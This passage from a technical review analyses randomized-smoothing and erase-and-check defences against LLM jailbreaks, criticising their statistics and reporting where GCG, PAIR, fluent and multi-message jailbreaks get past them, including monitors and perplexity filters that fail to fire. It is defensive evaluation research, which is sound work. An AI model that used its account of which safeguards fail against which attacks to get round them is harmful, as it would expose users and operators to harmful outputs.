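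The problem is clearer with patches. In the same prompt, a 24-character patch misses the suffix entirely at 117 of its 217 possible positions. The "tighter" formula assumes that the attack fails on 79% of these copies, because ASR(0) is 0.208, even though the wrapper hasn't touched the suffix. With k = 10 and ε = 0.10, the values the paper derives for patches, the formula gives α = 0.84 and a DSP of 0.998 for ten copies. But suppose an attack is as fragile as possible, working whenever its suffix is intact and failing whenever a patch touches it. Its true α is 100/217, or 0.46, and its DSP is 0.52.

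### Sampling error

Even when a rate is well defined, a test only estimates it. With 15 survivors among 300 attacks, as in the SmoothVLM example, the true rate could be about 8% instead of 5%. In the case study, changing ε from 0.05 to 0.08 lowers α from 0.93 to 0.90. This change raises the chance that the attack gets through from 1.4% to 2.8% with three copies, and about sevenfold, from 2 to 15 in 100,000, with ten.

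The effect grows with N because an attack must succeed on more copies. With ten copies, it must succeed on at least six, so the risk increases roughly with the sixth power of the chance of success on one copy. A DSP very close to 1 is therefore credible only if ε is known very accurately.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra use Agresti–Coull intervals for their measured rates. This method adds about two successes and two failures to the count before calculating the interval, and it works well for low rates. But in their case study they take k directly from the fitted curve, without allowing for error. If each point on the curve is based on 500 attacks, the measured rate has to be 3% or lower for the upper end of its interval to fall below 5%. The swap curve first reaches 3% at the eighth change, so a careful user would set k = 8 instead of 6. Three copies then give a DSP of 0.91, which misses the target,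 and five give 0.96.

If 59 attacks are tested and none survives, the result supports ε ≤ 0.05 with 95% confidence. Supporting ε ≤ 0.01 at the same confidence takes 299 attacks with no survivors. These have to be different attacks. Running ten random copies of each of 30 suffixes produces 300 results, but they are evidence about only 30 suffixes.

### Which attacks the rate counts

Suppose a team builds 1,000 attacks, of which 305 work on the undefended model and 44 still work after six changes. The attack success rate (ASR) after six changes is 4.4%, but 14% of the attacks that originally worked (44 of 305) still do. The second figure is the relevant one for a defence, which only needs to stop attacks that would work without it.

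The swap curve for Llama2 is 0.305 at zero changes and 0.044 at six. The paper doesn't state whether its rates include attacks that never worked. The low starting value suggests that they do, because a curve for only working attacks should start near 1. In that case, ε at six changes is about 0.14 for working attacks, and the bound on α drops to 0.84. Three copies then give a DSP of 0.93, and the organization in the case study needs five copies to reach 95%.

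The exact correction is uncertain because the starting values are doubtful. The swap and patch curves should start at the same value, since no characters have been changed at that point, but one starts at 0.305 and the other at 0.208. For GCG on Llama2, Robey and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 51% without a defence, which would make ε about 0.09. Vicuna's curves also start lower than Llama2's, although in the earlier SmoothLLM experiments GCG worked far more often on a larger version of Vicuna than on Llama2. The fits may leave out the rate at zero changes, and the true rate may fall too steeply at first for the fitted curves to match.

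The margin in the case study offsets some of this error. Averaged over six or more changes, the ASR among working attacks is 0.07 instead of 0.14, and three copies still give a DSP of 0.98. But the paper's own rule, which picks the smallest k at which the ASR falls to 5%, gives k = 14 for working attacks. At p = 10% only 6% of copies have that many changes in the suffix, so the operator would have to raise p to around 20%. The correction is larger for patches, where the paper's ε of 0.10 becomes 0.46 and the bound on α can't exceed 0.54 however many characters the wrapper changes.

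*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that "attack success rate" means different things in different studies, and even within the same study. Some studies count a request as broken if any one of several attempts works, which raises the rate. An attack that succeeds on 5% of copies will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 40% of the time, but only the 5% rate can serve as an estimate of ε.

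The judge affects the count as well. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which a chatbot was repeatedly asked harmful questions without any attack. A check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, a language model acting as judge gave 50%, and an informal review by hand gave about 42%. Some of the floor in the fitted curves may likewise be harmless replies that the judge misread. Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that the floor varies with how the jailbreak detector interacts with each model's outputs. If the judge flags harmless replies, the estimate of ε is too high and the guarantee is merely pessimistic, but if it misses harmful ones, the estimate is too low.

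### Pooling attacks that differ

The most serious error, which arose with SmoothVLM, is treating a rate measured over many attacks as though it applied to each one. Suppose 5% of attacks survive every random change and the rest survive none. With α = 0.95 and ten copies, the vote formula predicts that about 3 attacks in a million will get through. In fact 5 in 100 do, so the formula underestimates the risk by a factor of about 18,000.

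Real attacks probably fall somewhere between this extreme and the opposite one, in which all attacks are equally sturdy. In every row of the next table the average ASR on a single copy is 5%, and the wrapper uses ten copies:

| How the attacks differ | Share that gets through the vote |
|---|---|
| Every attack succeeds on 5% of copies | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Success rates vary moderately around 5% | 2 in 1,000 |
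| One attack in ten succeeds on half its copies, the rest never succeed | 4 in 100 |
| One attack in twenty always succeeds, the rest never succeed | 5 in 100 |

The second row uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of under seven percentage points. Even this modest variation makes the risk about 700 times larger than the formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also uses beta distributions to model the unknown success probability of an attacker who tries repeatedly.

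In general, each attack j has its own per-copy success probability α_j, and the vote raises or lowers the chance for that attack alone. So the average DSP over a set of attacks is

average of DSP(α_j),

while pooling calculates

DSP(average of α_j).

With more than one copy, the DSP isn't linear in α, so the average DSP over a set of attacks generally differs from the DSP computed from their average α, unless all the attacks have the same α. The binomial formula assumes that outcomes on different copies are independent. This holds for a fixed attack but not across a mixed set, because an attack that beat the first copy is more likely to be a robust one and to beat the second as well. Voting can therefore amplify the success probability of a single input, but not an average over inputs.

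Pooling can also make a defence look worse than it is. If 60% of attacks survive every change and 40% survive none, the formula with α = 0.4 and twenty copies predicts that the defence stops 24% of attacks, but it stops 40%.

The definition in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* avoids the problem because it refers to one suffix at a time. But the recommended way to estimate k and ε still has the problem, because it uses an ASR averaged over hundreds of prompts. The same problem can arise with the theory that Lin and colleagues offer for evaluating any smoothing-based defence against jailbreaks. It also starts from a per-copy success probability, so a user who supplies an average will get a misleading answer.

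Running every attack on two independent random copies and counting how many succeed on both can reveal strong pooling. With 300 attacks, fewer than one should succeed on both on average if each attack succeeds on 5% of copies, compared with about 15 if 5% of the attacks always succeed and the rest always fail.

### Measuring α one attack at a time

A better approach is to measure α directly for each attack. This does not require k, ε or the suffix length, so it also works for attacks that have no suffix.

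1. Fix everything that can affect α: the model version and its settings, the judge, the type of change and p. A result for one combination doesn't carry over to another.

2. Collect attacks made by several methods, with several settings for each. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best of three instruction templates for PAIR reached an ASR of 69% on the model Mistral-7B, while the three together covered 88%. A test with one template would have missed some of the attacks that work.

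3. Run each attack without the defence, keep those that work and report how many did not. Put the bare requests to the model the same number of times, as a baseline for the judge's errors and for requests that the model answers anyway.

4. Divide the attacks into a development set and a held-out set. Keep all attacks on the same request together, and reserve at least one whole method for the held-out set. Choose p, N and the vote threshold on the development set only.

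5. For each held-out attack, run the model on, say, 100 random copies of the whole prompt and count how many stop the attack. Calculate a lower confidence bound on α by the Clopper–Pearson method. If 93 of 100 copies stop it, the 95% lower bound is 0.87.

6. Put each lower bound into the vote formula separately. A bound of 0.87 gives a DSP of at least 0.999 for ten copies. Report the lowest values as well as the average.

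With 300 held-out attacks, about 15 of the bounds in step 5 could be too high if each has a 5% chance of error. Dividing the 5% by 300 makes all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence. This lowers the bounds moderately. For an attack that fails on all 100 copies, the lower bound drops from 0.97 to 0.92.

These figures describe only the attacks in the test, so a claim about new attacks needs one more calculation. Suppose 297 of the 300 held-out attacks have a lower bound on α above 0.85 and three do not. With 95% confidence, at most 2.6% of similar attacks have an α below 0.85. Of the rest, a vote over ten copies lets through at most 0.14%. The total failure rate is therefore at most 2.7%, which means an average DSP of at least 97%. The two allowances for error add up, so the combined confidence is 90%. The calculation applies only to attacks drawn from the same sources as the test set,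 and an attacker who finds one with an α below 0.85 can reuse it.

More copies would shrink the 0.14% but not the 2.6%. Even if all 300 attacks had passed, the corresponding limit would be 1%, so a test of this size can't support a claim of three failures in a million for new attacks.

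## Testing whether random changes disable the attack

Random changes stop an attack only if they destroy details the attack depends on. GCG suffixes usually depend on such details, but a jailbreak written as a story does not. An operator can't know in advance which kind of attack will arrive, so a test has to include both. It also has to account for the judge's mistakes and for attackers who know about the defence.

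### Attacks carried by meaning

Random changes stop a fluent jailbreak only if they make the text unintelligible to the model, which would also prevent the model from answering a harmless question. There may therefore be no perturbation rate that blocks the jailbreak and still lets the model answer harmless questions.

An attack written as a story is spread throughout the text, so the attacked length in the SmoothLLM formula approaches the length of the whole prompt. Nearly every changed character then falls inside the attack. This would help the defender if k, the number of changes needed to disable the attack, stayed the same, but k also rises.

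The fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected average about 396 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or roughly 1,600 characters, so the wrapper overwrites 160 characters at p = 10%. If the whole prompt counts as the attack, the formula gives α above 0.99 for k = 155, 0.20 for k = 160 and zero for k = 161 or more. The result therefore depends on whether k exceeds the number of overwritten characters, but nobody knows how to work out k for a story. The formal version of the guarantee by Robey and colleagues assumes that k is no larger than this number.

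No single number of changes can serve as the threshold for disabling an attack written as a story. A paraphrase of the same length can differ from the original in nearly every position and still work, while the same number of random changes would turn the story into gibberish. An operator therefore has to measure α.

Lin and colleagues showed how much the kind of attack matters by applying one type of change at a time to attacks on Vicuna, with p = 10% and ten copies. GCG represents attacks that depend on exact characters, and PAIR represents attacks that depend on meaning.

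| Change | GCG, attack success rate | PAIR, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 98% |
| Character insertion | 6% | 78% |
| Character swap | 3% | 72% |
| Contiguous patch | 10% | 78% |
| Word insertion | 23% | 60% |
| Word deletion | 26% | 60% |
| Word substitution | 17% | 50% |

Changing characters stopped nearly all the GCG attacks but left about three quarters of the PAIR attacks working. Changing whole words stopped more PAIR attacks, presumably because it affects the meaning, but fewer GCG attacks. The PAIR percentages in the paper are all even numbers, which suggests a sample of 50 requests. A measured rate of 50% would then have a 95% range of 37% to 63%, so the differences between one word operation and another may be due to chance, but the difference between GCG and PAIR is far too large to be.

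### The 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues carried out the broadest test of this problem so far. For each of six defences, they identified the condition it relies on and predicted what would happen if fluent jailbreaks violated that condition. They report that they fixed the predictions before looking at the results. They ran 100 prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-r1, Phi-4, Granite 4.1, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6) and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to classify the replies.

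Of the audit's 13,800 records, 6,000 are for the conversation monitor and 3,000 are for the perplexity filter, because the team tried the filter at five thresholds. SmoothLLM has 600, one for each combination of model and prompt.

| Defence | Assumption tested | Phi-4 ASR | Granite ASR | Mean ASR, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | The attack is a short suffix that character changes break | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
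| Erase-and-check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes a plainly harmful request | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and having the model refill them removes the attack | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites that keep the meaning break the attack | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks look improbable to a language model | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |
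| Sequential monitor (four-message attacks) | Harmful messages steadily raise a suspicion score | 56.1% | 59.9% | 42.1% |

For SmoothLLM, the team predicted an α near zero and an attack success rate at or above the undefended rate. The definition of k-instability applies only to attacks that work without the defence, which here means 80 of the 600 combinations of model and prompt. The results fit the prediction, but they don't show that α is zero. With ten copies, an attack with α = 0.3 still gets through 85% of the time, so a vote that stops very little shows only that α is well below one half for most of the working attacks. (The audit reprints the SmoothLLM formula with its misprinted coefficient. This does no harm here, because the sum has no terms when k exceeds the number of changed characters.)

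To explain the rise on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, Pratap and colleagues suggest that misprints leave the meaning intact but disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal, so a model that was close to refusing complies instead. If so, a higher perturbation rate should make the rise larger, but they did not test this.

Voting alone could explain part of the rise, because the undefended rate comes from one reply per prompt and the defended rate comes from a vote over ten. A prompt that succeeds on 75% of single replies would succeed in 92% of such votes. Voting could raise the rate on Phi-4 from 24% to at most about 30%.

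Another possibility is that the runs differed in some way unrelated to the defence. DeepSeek-r1 complied with none of the 100 prompts in the undefended run but with 11 under erase-and-check. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't have caused the increase. If the two runs had otherwise been alike, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. Since 11 points are unexplained here, it is hard to attribute the 14-point difference under SmoothLLM to the defence itself.

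In the paper's single-message tests, Self-Denoised Smoothing, which also uses random changes, cut Granite's rate from 56% to 28%. This drop is larger than the Phi-4 rise, which the paper calls the largest effect in those tests, and it would remain significant after a correction for all 30 comparisons. However, the defence did not help Phi-4, and 43 of its 600 runs ended in errors, so the drop justifies further tests but not yet relying on the method.

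Erase-and-check deletes text instead of changing it at random. It removes more and more of the end of the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Its theorem covers a harmful request followed by a short attack. The audit allowed it to delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, and the attack success rate was 13.16% at all three limits. For each prompt, the filter judged the shortened versions either all safe (84% of records) or all unsafe (16%). Both results are what one would expect if no part of the text carries the attack by itself.

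There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The rates are identical at all three depths, which suggests that the team reused replies or fixed the models' randomness, because fresh replies would have varied a little. The paper also counts 91 successful jailbreaks among the prompts whose shortened versions were all unsafe, although the wrapper's rule should have blocked all of them.

The audit also tested other kinds of defence. The perplexity detector never fired in 3,000 records, because fluent jailbreaks look like ordinary text. On attacks spread over four messages, the monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and 15% of those that did not. The audit did not run these attacks without a defence, so the monitor's effect on the success rate is unknown. Tests with single messages can mislead. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all 100 single prompts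 without a defence, complied in 75.7% of the four-message conversations.

The audit is a preprint that tested SmoothLLM at only one setting, using prompts that were not tuned to beat a particular defence. It tests the scope of the SmoothLLM guarantee and does not refute the theorem, because these prompts fall outside the theorem's premise.

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

In May 2026, Lin and colleagues published a defence meant to handle both kinds of attack. It damages characters or words in each copy of the input, then repairs the copy before the model sees it. To repair a copy, the defence corrects the spelling, changes verb tenses, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats. It picks one of these seven repairs at random or lets a small network choose. The team trained this network by rewarding both stopped attacks and useful answers to honest requests.

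The defence includes a repair step because chatbots have seen little garbled text in training and may respond to it unpredictably. In one example, the repair turned a nonsense suffix into readable instructions about updating databases, and the model refused the request. The risk is that the repair restores the attack. Lin and colleagues reply that the damage affects a few words while the repair rewrites the whole prompt, so the two don't cancel out. This argument is convincing for nonsense suffixes, but less so for role-play attacks, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the story.

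The theorem behind the method states how large α must be. Let r be the accepted probability that the vote fails. (The paper calls it ε, but it has nothing to do with the error term ε.) If

α(p) ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/r) / (2N) ),

then the DSP is at least 1 − r. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value.

For ten copies and r = 0.05, the theorem requires α ≥ 0.89. The exact binomial formula shows that about 0.70 is enough, so the paper's description of the bound as "tight" is wrong. With ten copies, the bound also cannot guarantee a DSP above 99.3%, because that would require α to exceed one. With two copies, which the paper suggests for reducing computation, the limit is 63%. The binomial formula is the better choice when α is known.

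To connect α with the perturbation rate, Lin and colleagues assume that

α(p) ≥ α(0) + L p,

and call L a Lipschitz constant. Normally a Lipschitz constant is a limit on how *fast* a function can change. Here L is the *slowest* rate at which α may rise, which is a different and much more demanding assumption. They also set α(0) = 0, meaning that the unchanged attack always works. The required perturbation rate is then

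p ≥ (1 / 2L) × ( 1 + √( (2/N) ln(1/r) ) ).

A large L means that small changes break the attack. With ten copies, r = 0.05 and p = 5%, L has to be about 18, so α must rise by at least 18 percentage points for each percent of the prompt that the wrapper changes.

The paper proves only the step from α to the DSP. It assumes the growth condition and gives no value of L for any model or attack and no α for individual prompts. It argues that repair raises L by changing more of the text. But the number of changed characters is a poor measure of whether an attack that depends on meaning still works, since a paraphrase can change most of the characters and keep the attack.

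The method counts a defence as successful when the vote ends in refusal. A wrapper that refused everything would therefore have a DSP of 1, so DSP needs to be read alongside a measure of helpfulness. The formula also leaves out the harm from a vote to accept, after which the model receives the attack unchanged.

The next table gives attack success rates for the version with the trained network. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

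| Model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | PAIR, repaired copies | AutoDAN-Turbo, no defence | AutoDAN-Turbo, SmoothLLM | AutoDAN-Turbo, repaired copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 52% | 20% | 80% | 52% | 38% |
| Llama-2 | 12% | 6% | 2% | 31% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 24% | 10% | 60% | 53% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 34% | 12% | 64% | 56% | 31% |

At most 1% of GCG attacks succeeded on the three models tested. The method also preserved more of the models' usefulness. On an instruction-following test, Vicuna scored 38.1% without a defence, 36.7% with repaired copies and 19.8% with SmoothLLM. Erase-and-check stopped more of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna, letting through 6%, but lowered its instruction-following score to 19.3%.

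These results are clear improvements on SmoothLLM, but they also show that the theorem's condition often fails. An attack with α = 0.89 would get past a vote over ten copies less than once in 3,000 tries. On three of the models, 31% to 38% of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks succeeded, so about a third of those attacks must have had a lower α.

### When the judge is wrong

All these measurements depend on a judge, and some judges score confused replies to garbled prompts as jailbreaks. In Robey and colleagues' example, this happened because the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on the judge's list. They advise keeping the perturbation rate low enough to preserve the prompt's meaning, but they don't report how often the error occurred, so nobody can correct the published rates for it.

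The effect on α is easy to calculate if the error rates are known. Let a be the share of harmless replies that the judge scores as jailbreaks (false positives), and b the share of harmful replies that it scores as safe (false negatives). Then

measured α = α(1 − a) + (1 − α)b.

The table applies this to SmoothLLM with ten copies. The last column takes into account that the same judge chooses which reply the user receives.

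| True α | False positives | False negatives | Measured α | Calculated DSP | User gets a harmless reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.90 | 20% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 30% | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

False negatives can raise the measured α above one half when the true value is below it. In the last row, extra copies would move the calculated DSP towards 1. But 31% of the replies that the judge accepts are harmful, so the chance of a harmless reply could not exceed 69%, however many copies the wrapper made.

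Judge error can also distort comparisons between defences. Garbled copies produce more confused replies than repaired ones. If the judge counts every reply without a refusal phrase as acceptance, repair will improve the score even when it stops no additional attacks. Lin and colleagues found that adding the repair step cut the GCG success rate on Vicuna from 7.2% to zero. Some of that gain could come from clearer refusals, and people would have to read the replies to measure how much.

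### Attackers who know the defence

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with attacks optimized against a stand-in for it. These attacks did no better against the real defence than ordinary GCG attacks. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test with patches optimized against SmoothVLM's masking and reported extremely low attack success rates.

Both results are encouraging, but neither limits how often a better attack could succeed. The success rate of the best attack found so far is only a lower bound on that of the best possible attack, and a stronger search could raise it.

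A failed search rules out very little because there are so many possible attacks. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10¹⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 95 characters. If one in ten million of them defeated the defence, 10¹⁸³ suffixes would work. A search that tried 256,000 at random, the number of queries in a default GCG run, would still find none of them 97% of the time. GCG is far more efficient than random search, but the team had to run it against a stand-in, and it may have failed only because the stand-in was a poor guide to the real defence.

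The SmoothVLM result has a similar weakness. The search took about 50 minutes on one graphics card and never reached the score that Sun and colleagues consider necessary for a working attack. They conclude that such attacks are very hard to find, but the result covers only one search method and one compute budget.

Lin and colleagues let PAIR attack each defended model directly. The success rate against repaired copies rose slightly, from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5. Against SmoothLLM on Vicuna, it rose from 52% to 60%. The test used only 50 requests, so each one accounts for two percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a modest advantage from attacking the defended model directly.

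### A test plan

The procedure for measuring α one attack at a time still applies. The steps below extend it to test whether random changes are what stops the attack.

1. Collect at least 60 working attacks from each family that the guarantee is supposed to cover. These should include optimized suffixes, requests rewritten by a machine, fluent jailbreaks from public sources and attacks spread over several messages. Report each family separately. With fewer than about 60, even a perfect result can't support a failure rate below 5%.

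2. Keep the prompts that the undefended model refused as a separate group. They can't show a benefit, but they can reveal a defence that turns refusals into compliance.

3. Test several perturbation rates, such as 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Run a set of honest requests at the same rates and score the answers.

4. Run the model on 100 random copies of each attack at each rate. At least 59 of the 100 must stop the attack before the 95% lower bound on α exceeds one half.

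5. As a control, run the model 100 times on each unchanged attack, without the defence. This gives α at p = 0, which Lin and colleagues assumed to be zero. Then apply the vote to groups of ten of these replies. Any difference between the vote and the single replies is due to voting alone.

6. Mix the defended and undefended runs in random order, so that unexplained differences like those in the audit affect both sides equally.

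7. Have people label a random sample of replies from every family and rate, without knowing which setting produced them. Include replies that the judge accepted as well as those it rejected, and use the labels to estimate both error rates.

8. Give part of the budget to attackers who know the defence. Report how much they spent along with their success rate, and describe the result as the best attack found.

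With four families, the first seven steps need about 144,000 runs on attacks. Lin and colleagues report that one undefended run takes 0.7 seconds. At that speed, the runs would take about 28 hours on one machine.

The way α changes with p then shows what the defence is doing.

| As p rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| α rises well above one half while honest answers stay good | Random changes disable the attack |
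| α rises only when honest answers also get worse | The attack is carried by meaning |
| α falls, and people confirm that the replies are harmful | Random changes help the attacker |
| Measured α falls, but people find the replies harmless | The judge misreads confused replies |

An operator can state a DSP for a family only in the first case, and only at perturbation rates where answers to honest users stay good.

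## Choosing a guarantee that does not assume fragile attacks

A defender who doesn't want to assume that attacks break under random changes can instead assume a limit on the attack's size. The guarantee then covers every attack of up to, say, 20 added tokens, including undiscovered ones. Such a guarantee is harder to get for language models than for image classifiers, because replacing a single word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The certified sizes are therefore mostly small, and one recent paper reports sizes far larger than its proof allows.

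### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a safety filter, a model that labels text as harmful or safe before the chatbot sees it. Its method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on up to d shortened versions, each with one more token removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

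Suppose the filter recognises "Explain how to build a bomb" as harmful, and an attacker adds three tokens that make the full text look safe. With d = 5, the checks run as follows:

- Explain how to build a bomb zx ! describing: safe
- Explain how to build a bomb zx !: safe
- Explain how to build a bomb zx: safe
- Explain how to build a bomb: harmful, so the wrapper blocks the prompt

The attacker can influence the filter's label for any version that still contains part of the suffix. But the fourth version is the original request, so the filter labels it as it would without an attack. This holds for every filter and every suffix of up to d tokens, so the proof does not use k or ε.

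Kumar and colleagues extend the idea to a block of tokens inserted anywhere in the prompt and to separate tokens scattered through it. The wrapper then has to erase every block, or every set of tokens, that could be the attack. For a prompt of 20 tokens and d = 6, the number of versions grows quickly:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
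| Anywhere, separately | 60,460 |

A user with a harmless prompt has to wait for all the checks, because the wrapper stops early only when it finds something harmful. With DistilBERT, a small text classifier, as the filter, checking a harmless prompt took 0.3 seconds for blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens.

The theorem is about an average over harmful prompts P:

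average of erase-and-check(P + suffix) ≥ average of filter(P), for every suffix of at most d tokens,

where each term is 1 if the prompt is labelled harmful and 0 if not. So an operator can measure the guarantee on ordinary harmful prompts, without running any attacks. On AdvBench, the filter caught 92% of the prompts when it was Llama2 and all of 120 test prompts when it was DistilBERT.

The filter's accuracy limits the guarantee. Llama2's answers vary from run to run, so its 92% detection rate could mean that it catches each prompt 92% of the time, or that it always misses 8% of them. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the missed prompts can reuse it without a suffix. DistilBERT always gives the same answer to the same text, so with this filter the proof also holds for each prompt it catches. It caught all 120 test prompts, but its miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%,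 at 95% confidence. The test prompts also came from the same repetitive collection as its training data, so its accuracy on other requests may be lower.

A reworded request counts as a different prompt P, and the theorem gives no reason to think the filter will recognise it. This is consistent with the 2026 audit, where fluent jailbreaks succeeded about as often with erase-and-check as without it.

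The proof also assumes that the suffix is appended as separate tokens, but a user sends text. If a request ends in "bomb" and the suffix begins with "ard", the software may treat "bombard" as one token, and then erasing whole tokens never restores the original request. Erasing one character at a time would solve this, but it takes several times as many checks.

More checks also cause more false alarms. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but a filter might flag it once the last word is removed. Against suffixes, the wrapper passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When the block could be anywhere, Llama2's accuracy and speed became much worse beyond 12 tokens. DistilBERT did better, probably because its training included shortened versions of safe prompts.

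Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random sample of each prompt's shortened versions. Without erasing, suffixes of 20 tokens made DistilBERT label every harmful prompt safe. Checking 30% of the versions raised detection above 90%. Since the sample contains the original harmful prompt only about 30% of the time, most of these detections must have come from versions a few tokens longer or shorter than the original. No theorem covers those versions, so this faster method has no guarantee.

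### Proving something about a randomized filter

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates what the random changes in SmoothLLM and similar defences can guarantee without assuming that attacks are fragile. The changes are applied to copies of a prompt, and a safety filter flags the prompt when the share of copies it classifies as harmful is above a threshold τ.

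Like the proof by Cohen and colleagues, this proof works by finding the worst possible filter that flags a share p_A of the copies of the original harmful prompt. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of fixed capacity. The solver sorts the possible copies by how much more likely the attack makes them, then flags copies from the bottom of the list until they account for a share p_A of the original prompt's copies. For Gaussian noise, the two proofs give the same answer.

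Random masking shows how small the result is. Let the wrapper mask each token with probability β, and let the attacker replace d tokens. The two prompts produce identical copies only when the masks hide all d replaced tokens, which has probability β^d. After the attack, the flagged share is therefore at least

p_A − (1 − β^d).

If β = 0.1 and the filter flags every copy of the original, this minimum is 0.1 after one replacement and 0.01 after two, so a majority vote gives no certificate. Chen and colleagues nevertheless report an average certified size of 2.00 tokens for this kind of masking with GPT-4o as the filter. That average requires a threshold of 0.01 or lower, so the filter has to flag a prompt when one copy in a hundred looks harmful. Their filter prompt is strict, and they report that it raised no false alarms on several collections of normal requests.

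For SmoothLLM's character swaps on GPT-4o, the average is 3.84 characters. Against added suffixes, with β = 0.25, the averages are 6.41 tokens for random token replacement and 5.26 characters for SmoothLLM. The 6.41 figure is for GPT-4o according to the abstract, but for Llama-3-8B according to the table caption. A typical GCG suffix against Llama2 has about 95 characters.

The number of copies such a filter needs rises just as steeply. For six replaced tokens and masks at β = 0.25, the guaranteed share is 0.25⁶, or about one copy in 4,000. The filter would need about 12,000 copies for a 95% chance that at least one is flagged.

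The certified radii are small partly because the proofs are weak and partly because a small edit can make a harmful request harmless. Replacing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", which a good filter should let through. Chen and colleagues estimate that even a human judge would have an average radius of only 2.12 tokens or 4.04 characters on AdvBench, so the certificates for GPT-4o are close to the limit, though they fall further short of it for longer requests.

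The same team attacked the defences using 20-token suffixes and full access to the models. Four defences without randomness, including a perplexity filter, withstood between 0% and 2% of the attacks, while SmoothLLM withstood 62% to 68%. Chen and colleagues doubt that this reflects real strength, because random changes also make it hard for the attacker to tell which suffixes are better during the search. SmoothLLM's robustness to the best possible 20-token suffix is unknown, since its certificate covers only about five characters and the attack results give only an upper limit on robustness.

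Chen and colleagues focus on the filter. Their method could also cover a chatbot's replies if a judge labels each one safe or unsafe, but they warn that the resulting bound may not be practical. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* certifies replies by sorting them into classes such as harmful and harmless. The certificate guarantees that the judge's label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong.

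### Deleting words at a rate that depends on length

Real attackers add and remove tokens as well as replacing them. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers all three by limiting the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The defence drops each token from each copy of the input independently with probability ψ, the deletion rate.

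Two texts that are a few edits apart still share most of their tokens in the same order. If the deletions remove every token the texts don't share, the remaining text could have come from either. For r replacements, this happens with probability ψ^r, so a label's vote share falls by at most 1 − ψ^r.

With ψ = 0.9 and a vote share of 0.99, the share after six replacements is at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.531) = 0.52. After seven, it could be as low as 0.47, so the certificate covers up to six replacements.

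Long texts usually remain understandable after heavier deletion. AdaptDel therefore raises the rate with length, leaving about the same number of tokens in each copy, down to a minimum rate for short texts. If that number is 20, a text of 1,000 tokens gets a rate of 0.98, and a vote share of 0.99 then certifies 33 replacements. An attacker who adds tokens also changes the deletion rate, so the proof has to find the worst case for each combination of insertions, deletions and replacements. (The printed pseudocode returns the first distance that fails the test. The text correctly describes returning the last one that passes.)

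Huang and colleagues tested the method on review ratings, spam and unreliable news, using 1,000 copies to predict each label and 4,000 to certify it. Compared with earlier methods, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most two percentage points. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only roughly five extra edits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and texts of a few hundred tokens, each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

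The proof assumes nothing about how attacks work, but the experiments used RoBERTa, a small text classifier, and did not include jailbreaks. A jailbreak suffix would be difficult to cover, because certifying 20 inserted tokens with a vote share of 0.99 and a fixed deletion rate requires deleting about 97% of tokens. A 100-token prompt would shrink to about three tokens, too few to show what the user wants. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues address such changes directly, for instance synonym substitution.

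### A theorem that claims too much

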